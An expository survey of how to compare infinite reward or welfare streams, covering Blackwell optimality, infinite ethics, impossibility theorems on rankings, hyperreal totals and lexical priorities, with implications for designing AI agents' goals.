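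Blackwell optimality is harder to learn because it depends on whether policies have exactly the same average reward. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) describes a process in which one policy has an average reward of 2 and another has 2 + θ, where θ is unknown. The second policy is better if θ is even slightly above zero, but if θ is exactly zero, the averages tie and the first policy is better because it collects more reward at the beginning. The agent sees only noisy rewards, so no amount of data can prove that θ is exactly zero.

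Their algorithm treats actions as tied if they differ by less than a margin that shrinks slowly with time. The margin is 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after 100 million. In any communicating process, the chance that the algorithm recommends a policy that isn't Blackwell-optimal shrinks to zero. But it can stop and certify its answer at a chosen confidence level only if exactly one policy satisfies the equation for g and b in every state. Boone and Tuynman prove that no algorithm of this kind can do better, even if it only has to find a policy with the best average. They suggest accepting nearly optimal policies instead, as Lee and colleagues do.

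Traps are not an obstacle if the process is known. With Grand-Clément and Petrik's bound on γ, standard methods for discounted problems can find a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time. The necessary γ may have hundreds of digits, but the number of digits grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan (2025), in *Efficient Computation of Blackwell Optimal Policies using Rational Functions*, treat values as functions of γ instead of picking one γ very close to 1.

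Other recent work extends undiscounted learning to harder goals, but mostly keeps the assumption of weak communication. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives guarantees for agents whose model of the environment may be somewhat wrong, and *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) gives them for agents that must respect constraints. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) studies processes in which an agent can end up in one of several groups of states and never leave, but its explicit figure for how much data policy gradient methods need is for weakly communicating processes.

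Blackwell's criterion is also useful for tasks that end. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to train language models to reason accurately without writing more than necessary. Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct answer, discounted by a factor of γ for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. It can be right 90% of the time with 1,000 tokens, 90% of the time with 500, or 80% of the time with 100. At γ = 0.999, the 100-token answer scores highest, so the model would give up accuracy for brevity. For every γ above about 0.9997, the 500-token answer scores highest because it reaches the best available accuracy with the fewest tokens.

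## Comparing infinite futures by differences and by infinite numbers

Averages, overtaking and limits of discounted sums compare futures by taking rewards in order of time, but an agent's goal can also be the welfare of everyone, wherever and whenever they live. If the universe contains infinitely many inhabited planets with mostly happy inhabitants, total welfare is already infinite. Bostrom's problem of infinite ethics is that nothing we do then changes the total, not even saving a million lives or letting a million people die. If there is also infinite suffering, the total is undefined whatever we do.

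### Adding up the differences

The usual remedy is to subtract before adding. For each place, one takes the difference in value between two possible worlds, and then adds up the differences. A "place" can be a person, a moment or a position in space and time, and it counts as 0 in a world where it doesn't exist. Tarsney and Wilkinson give this example:

| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 | … |
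|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| World B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
| A − B | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | … |

Both totals are infinite, but the differences add up to 1, so A is better. Adding up only the first three places gives the same answer, because A has 2 there and B has 1. The worlds are identical from place 4 onwards, so the value in those places doesn't affect the comparison.

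The method gives a result only if the differences add up to the same total in every order. For the streams 1, 0, 1, 0… and 0, 1, 0, 1…, the differences are +1, −1, +1, −1…, which have no such total. Overtaking does rank these streams, but it requires the places to be in a fixed order, and people scattered through space have no natural order. When the method does give a result, almost every proposal for comparing infinite worlds gives the same one.

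Tarsney and Wilkinson extend the method to risky options. For each value that each place might have, they multiply the value by the difference between its probabilities under the two options. They then add up the results.

| Option | Coin | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Every later place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Heads | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| X | Tails | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | Heads | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
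| Y | Tails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over the first three places, X has an expected value of 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 and Y has 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Every later place has a 50% chance of a 1 under either option, so those places cancel out and X is better.

A place cancels out of the comparison between two actions if its possible outcomes have the same probabilities under both, even if the choice of action affects which outcome occurs. Boltzmann brains, which may form by chance in the far future, cancel out for this reason. Our actions might change which of them appear, through minute effects on gravity, but we have no evidence that any action makes a particular brain more likely. An agent can therefore consider only the places it can predictably affect. If there are finitely many of these, with finite expected values, the agent can rank all its options. If it also has finitely many options, it has a best one, which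 it can find by ordinary methods.

When an agent cares about average welfare, the lives it can't affect still matter to how it compares its options. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* suggests that such an agent should compare the welfare of each life it can affect with the average in the rest of the universe. If that average is 5, creating a life with a welfare of 7 counts as a gain of 2, and creating one with a welfare of 3 counts as a loss of 2. This method requires the infinite population to have a well-defined average.

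### Actions with infinite effects

An agent can't be certain that its effects are finite. Tarsney and Wilkinson mention speculative theories under which our descendants could create new universes, or perform infinitely many computations in a finite time. If these theories have any chance of being true, an action that makes humanity more likely to survive also improves the prospects of infinitely many possible people. Infinite effects arise even more easily if an agent counts what its choice is evidence for as well as what it causes. In an infinite universe, infinitely many near-duplicates of the agent may face the same choice, and the agent's decision is evidence about theirs.

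The table shows how the method handles several cases in which an infinite population might come to exist.

| Welfare of the population, place by place | Effect of the action | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1… | Raises its chance of existing from 50% to 51% | Better |
| Either 2, 2, 2, 2… or 1, 1, 1, 1… | Moves 0.1% of probability from the 1s to the 2s | Better, after an adjustment |
| 1, −1, 1, −1… | Raises its chance of existing from 50% to 51% | None |
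| 1, −1, 1, −1… | Replaces its members with different people | None |
| Either 2, 6, 2, 6… or 3, 4, 3, 4… | Moves 1% of probability from the second to the first | None |

In the top row, every place gains 0.01, so the sum is infinite in whatever order the gains are added, and no finite loss could outweigh it. In the next row, each place contributes +0.002 for the greater chance of a 2 and −0.001 for the smaller chance of a 1. The action is clearly an improvement, but with infinitely many terms of each sign, the sum depends on the order in which they are added. Tarsney and Wilkinson solve this by measuring value from a baseline of 1, which removes the negative terms and leaves each place contributing +0.001.

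The last three cases are harder because some places gain and others lose. In the final row, every odd-numbered place loses 0.01 and every even-numbered place gains 0.02. If the places were steps in time, we could decide by comparing the long-run averages, 4 and 3.5. If they are people with no fixed order, listing two gaining places for each losing one gives the opposite answer from listing five losing places for each gaining one.

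Tarsney and Wilkinson think that such options may be incomparable, and that we may face them whenever our choices affect the long-term future. An AI agent still has to do something, so its designers would need to add a rule for these cases. Choosing arbitrarily isn't safe, because the agent could swap A for an incomparable B, and then swap B for a slightly worse version of A, unless it remembered what it had given up.

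### Principles that conflict

Several principles that agree in finite worlds contradict one another in infinite ones. One is that only the number of people at each level of welfare matters, not who they are. Suppose there is exactly one person at each whole-number level (…, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …). If everyone's welfare rises by 1, there is still exactly one person at each level, so the principle counts the two worlds as equally good even though everyone is better off in the second. Most theories therefore require only that a world stays equally good when finitely many people swap welfare levels.

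The comparison also depends on whether the places are people or times. Suppose infinitely many people live forever, and person number n is happy for n days and then in pain forever. On any given day, only finitely many people are in pain and infinitely many are happy. But every person has finitely many happy days and infinitely many painful ones. This world looks wonderful when judged day by day but terrible when judged person by person. Tarsney and Wilkinson report that no ranking can count both every improvement for people and every improvement at positions in space and time.

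A third conflict concerns risk. In a finite world, an option is better if it raises the expected value at every place, and worse if it leads to a worse outcome whatever happens. With infinitely many places, the same option can do both. For example, an agent might be offered a gamble that draws a number n with probability 1/2ⁿ and then changes the agent's rewards at steps n and n + 1.

| n | Probability | Change at step n | Change at step n + 1 | Change in total |
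|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | +8 | −10 | −2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | +24 | −28 | −4 |
| n | 1/2ⁿ | +n · 2ⁿ | −(n + ½) · 2ⁿ | −2ⁿ⁻¹ |

The gamble lowers the total for every n, but it raises the expected reward by 1 at step 1 and by 1/2 at each later step. At step 3, for example, the expected change is 24/8 − 10/4 = 1/2. An agent that compares expected rewards step by step, as the average-reward and overtaking criteria do, would accept a gamble that is certain to leave it worse off. This example works only if rewards have no upper bound.

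### No continuous ranking and no single number

The remaining impossibility results concern ranking streams of welfare or reward over time under two conditions. Equal treatment requires that reordering finitely many steps leaves a stream equally good. The Pareto condition requires that one stream is better than another if it is better at some step and worse at none. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, points out that these conditions also describe a perfectly patient agent, which wants more reward at every step but doesn't care about the order of rewards.

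Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no complete ranking of this kind is continuous. Continuity here means that if every stream in a series is as good as x, and the largest gap between the streams and y at any step shrinks to zero, then y is as good as x. This is weaker than the continuity that Wyeth and Hutter require, since it doesn't make late steps less important.

To see the conflict, let x start with one generation at level 0. Blocks of generations follow: one generation at 1, two at 1/2 and 1, three at 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and so on. The hundredth block has the levels 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Give its top level to the first generation, and move each generation in the block down to the next level, with the last one getting 0. The first generation gains 1, and a hundred others lose 0.01 each. This only rearranges the levels of 101 generations, so the new stream is as good as x. If we use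 the millionth block instead, each generation in it loses only a millionth. As we use later blocks, the rearranged streams approach a stream in which the first generation has 1 and everyone else has the same level as in x. By continuity that stream is as good as x, but by the Pareto condition it's better.

For an agent, this means that an arbitrarily small error in every reward can matter. If every step has equal weight, infinitely many small errors can add up to a large one.

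Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no function can represent such a ranking by giving each stream a real number, whether or not the ranking is continuous. Their result holds even if every reward is 0 or 1.

1. Number the fractions between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream with a 1 at step n if qₙ is below r, and a 0 otherwise.
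2. Change one of the 0s in x(r) to a 1, and call the result x⁺(r). By the Pareto condition, x⁺(r) is better than x(r).
3. If s is larger than r, then x(s) has 1s at infinitely many steps where x(r) has 0s. By equal treatment, one can move the extra 1 in x⁺(r) to one of those steps. By the Pareto condition, x(s) is then better than x⁺(r).
4. If each stream had a number, there would be a gap between the numbers of x(r) and x⁺(r) for every r, and no two of these gaps would overlap. Each gap contains a fraction. But one can number all the fractions, and Georg Cantor proved that one can't number all the real numbers, so there aren't enough fractions to go round.

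Incomplete rankings can have the same problem. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, prove that no real-valued function preserves the overtaking criterion, which leaves many pairs of streams unranked. Standard learning algorithms store one real number for the value of each situation or action, so they can't represent a perfectly patient goal over all possible streams. They may be able to represent one over a smaller set of streams, or by using more than one number.

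### Complete rankings that nobody can write down

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings meeting both conditions exist. His proof starts with the pairs of streams that the conditions already settle, where rearranging finitely many steps of one stream makes it at least as good as the other at every step and better at some. A general theorem then extends this partial ranking to all pairs. But the theorem relies on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume that infinitely many arbitrary choices can be made without giving a rule for making them.

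Zame proves that this can't be avoided. The proof supposes that a complete ranking is regular enough for there to be a definite probability that one random stream ranks above another. In each stream, the welfare at each step is chosen at random between 0 and 1.

1. Letting finitely many steps trade places never changes which stream wins. By a theorem of probability known as the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, each stream's chance of winning must therefore be exactly 0 or exactly 1.
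2. The two streams have equal chances, and they can't both be certain to win, so both chances are 0. Random streams almost always tie. One can therefore pick a stream C that ties with almost every other stream.
3. A random stream has about a 58% chance of being below 3/4 at step 1, below 7/8 at step 2, below 15/16 at step 3 and so on. Take all streams of this kind, and add 1/8 at step 1, 1/16 at step 2, 1/32 at step 3 and so on. The raised streams stay between 0 and 1, and they also make up about 58% of all streams.
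4. Almost all the original streams tied with C, so almost all the raised ones are better than C. But then C doesn't tie with almost every stream, which is a contradiction.

The ranking therefore can't have such probabilities. Proving that sets without a well-defined probability or size exist takes more than the standard axioms of set theory without the full axiom of choice. Zame concludes that nobody can describe such a ranking explicitly, or prove that one exists using only those weaker axioms, which suffice for nearly all of economics and classical analysis.

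In a correction with the same title as Zame's paper, Greinecker and Nielsen prove that some complete ranking with equal treatment picks a winner in almost every pair of streams, though it has no explicit description. This disproves Zame's claim that every ranking with equal treatment fails to pick a winner in almost all pairs, but they show that his other theorems are sound. Zame's claim does hold for practical rules such as overtaking, because the difference between the running totals of two random streams is a random walk, which swings above and below zero forever, so neither stream stays ahead.

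Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. The proof uses only rewards of 0 and 1, and builds two streams from each endless list of steps. For the list 3, 10, 12, 40, …, the first stream has 1s from step 3 to 9, 0s at steps 10 and 11, 1s from 12 to 39, and so on. The second swaps the 0s and 1s from step 3 onwards. Lauwers colors the list red if the second stream is better and blue otherwise, then shows that deleting some of a list's entries can always change its color. For example, if this list is red, deleting the 3 swaps the two streams, except that the 1s at steps 3 to 9 become 0s, and the list turns blue. Every endless list therefore has endless sublists of both colors. A coloring like this also requires the axiom of choice. Lauwers compares the result to knowing that a treasure exists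 and that no one will ever find it.

An ultrafilter can give a complete ranking by sorting all sets of steps into "large" and "small". Of any set and its complement, exactly one is large. Any set that contains a large set is large, and so is the overlap of two large sets. Here, every finite set must also be small. Stream A is then at least as good as stream B if A's running total is at least as high on a large set of steps. For example, the stream whose runs of 1s and 0s keep doubling in length keeps moving ahead of a steady 0.5 per step and falling behind again. An ultrafilter settles the comparison by classifying the set of steps at which the doubling stream is ahead as either large or small, but nothing about the streams favors either choice.

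No designer can put an entire ultrafilter of this kind into a program. An agent could in principle settle each undecided comparison as it came up and keep its later choices consistent with the earlier ones, but its goals would then depend on the order in which it met the comparisons. But agents may not need a complete ranking of all streams. In a finite decision process, the limit of discounted sums already ranks every pair of stationary policies.

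### Infinite numbers

We can also keep the totals but use a number system with many infinite values. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) uses the hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small numbers and follow the usual rules of arithmetic. Each hyperreal is represented by an endless sequence of real numbers. Two sequences represent the same hyperreal if they agree on a large set of positions, where an ultrafilter determines which sets count as large. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents the infinite number ω (omega).

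The total of a stream is the sequence of its running totals. For 1, 1, 1, … the running totals are 1, 2, 3, …, and this sequence is the infinite number ω. For 0, 1, 1, 1, … they are 0, 1, 2, …, which is one less at every position, so the total is ω − 1.

| Stream | Total | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per step | 2ω | 2 |
| 1 per step | ω | 1 |
| 0, then 1 per step | ω − 1 | 1 |
| A billion steps of 0, then 1 per step | ω − 1,000,000,000 | 1 |
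| 0.1 per step | ω/10 | 0.1 |
| 1 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16…, otherwise 0 | √ω, rounded down | 0 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8… | 2^ω − 1 | infinite |

These totals reflect both infinite and finite differences. An agent that uses them would start any finite project that raised its income forever, and would also prefer a project without a billion idle steps to the same project with them. The totals satisfy both equal treatment and the Pareto condition. Basu and Mitra's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the totals aren't real numbers.

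Some totals depend on the ultrafilter. The stream 1, 0, 1, 0… totals (ω + 1)/2 if the ultrafilter counts the set of odd numbers as large, and ω/2 if it counts the set of even numbers as large. This stream is therefore either 3/4 better or 1/4 worse than 1/4, 1, 0, 1, 0…. Ord prefers to call one stream better only if it has the higher total under every ultrafilter. This rule gives exactly the same ranking as overtaking and leaves the same pairs unranked, but hyperreals also give the size of each difference. Ord accepts that overtaking is simpler if one only needs an order.

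Ord also suggests averaging over the ultrafilters, giving equal weight to those that contain the odd numbers and those that contain the even numbers. In this example, the average of 3/4 and −1/4 is 1/4, which is also the limit of the discounted differences. Ord finds the same kind of agreement for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, but hasn't found a general way to define the average.

On this approach, even a one-step delay can lower the total by an infinite amount. Putting a 0 in front of 1, 2, 3… gives 0, 1, 2, 3…, which lowers the total by ω. Taking 1 away from every step of the original would produce the same stream, so any ranking that meets the Pareto condition has to count the delayed stream as worse.

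Stopping the sum at ω is also arbitrary. Ord mentions the surreal numbers as an alternative. John Conway built them in stages, each time filling the gaps between earlier numbers with the simplest number that fits. In this system, ω is the simplest number larger than every whole number, so it is a less arbitrary choice of unit, though infinite sums are harder to define.

A richer number system doesn't guarantee a best policy. The agent that can collect 1 − 1/t once, at any step t, still does better by waiting, and its possible totals are all finite. A richer number system also doesn't fully solve the problem of risk. Ord's method adds up ordinary numbers, and doesn't directly apply to infinitely many terms that are themselves hyperreal. An agent like AIXI needs such a sum because it considers infinitely many environments, many of which could have infinite totals. It could work out its expected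 running total at each step and turn that sequence into a hyperreal. But it would then accept the gamble that always lowers its total, because its expected running total is higher with the gamble at every step.

### Goods that always come first

A short list of ordinary numbers can represent some infinite values. For example, the pair (1, −5) could stand for ω − 5. A lexical ranking compares such lists the way a dictionary orders words, by their first entries and then, if those are equal, by their second. Ord notes that these lists can't represent all the values in between, such as √ω.

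Two numbers are enough to compare stationary policies in a finite decision process. When γ is close to 1, the discounted total of each policy is about g/(1 − γ) + b, where g is its average reward and b is a finite correction. Under the limit of discounted sums, the policy with the higher g ranks first, and b matters only if the averages tie. The stream 1, 0, 1, 0… has the pair (1/2, 1/4), and 0, 1, 0, 1… has (1/2, −1/4), so the first is better by 1/2. A billion idle steps followed by 1 per step gives (1, −1,000,000,000). An agent that knows the process can rank all these policies and compute a best one with standard methods. An agent that has to learn from noisy rewards may never be able to confirm that two averages tie, so it can't be sure when to compare b.

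Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, argues that real-number rewards can't express some goals. Real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that enough copies of any positive number, however small, add up to more than any other number. Suppose an agent should prefer one diamond to any number of coins. If a coin has a reward of 0.001 and a diamond has a reward of a million, the agent will prefer a billion and one coins to the diamond. Alexander proves that real numbers can't accurately measure structures that lack the Archimedean property. He argues that a generally intelligent agent should be able to handle tasks whose rewards have such a structure, and concludes that traditional reinforcement learning probably won't produce one.

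The mathematical point is sound, but the conclusion about AI is much weaker. Finite rewards can give diamonds strict priority over coins if the number of coins is limited. If an agent can collect at most 1,000 coins, a reward of 1 per coin and 1,001 per diamond is enough. If the agent also has to choose between gambles, and any two options with different chances of a diamond differ by at least one in a million, a reward of just over a billion per diamond is enough. Shrinking rewards also work if there is no risk. If successive coins are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, any finite number of them is worth less than a diamond with a reward of 1. A system can also learn to follow a strict order of priority from ordinary rewards, because the rewards only have to favor the right choice in the cases it meets in training.

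A stronger objection to infinite values is that even a tiny chance of one outweighs any finite good. Suppose a stranger promises an agent 1 unit of reward per step forever in return for all its resources, and the agent thinks the promise has a one in 10³⁰ chance of being kept. With hyperreal values the offer is worth ω/10³⁰, which exceeds every finite amount, so the agent accepts. If another stranger makes the same promise with twice the credibility, the agent prefers that offer. Infinite numbers therefore let the agent rank chances of infinite payoffs, but they also make it ignore all finite goods unless those chances are exactly equal, which might never happen in practice. Lexical rankings have the same effect if one entry stands for an infinite good.

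Tarsney and Wilkinson accept this priority as a consequence of adding up value impartially and being neutral about risk. They think it strengthens the case for improving the far future, where almost all possible infinite effects lie. *On infinite ethics* points out that accepting such priorities doesn't help much, because the hard problem is ranking different infinite outcomes and the lotteries over them.

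An agent could also dismiss the stranger by ignoring very small probabilities. Tarsney and Wilkinson warn that such a rule is difficult to formulate. For example, an agent that ignored every risk of one in a billion or less would ignore each of a billion independent risks of that size, although together they would give a 63% chance of disaster.
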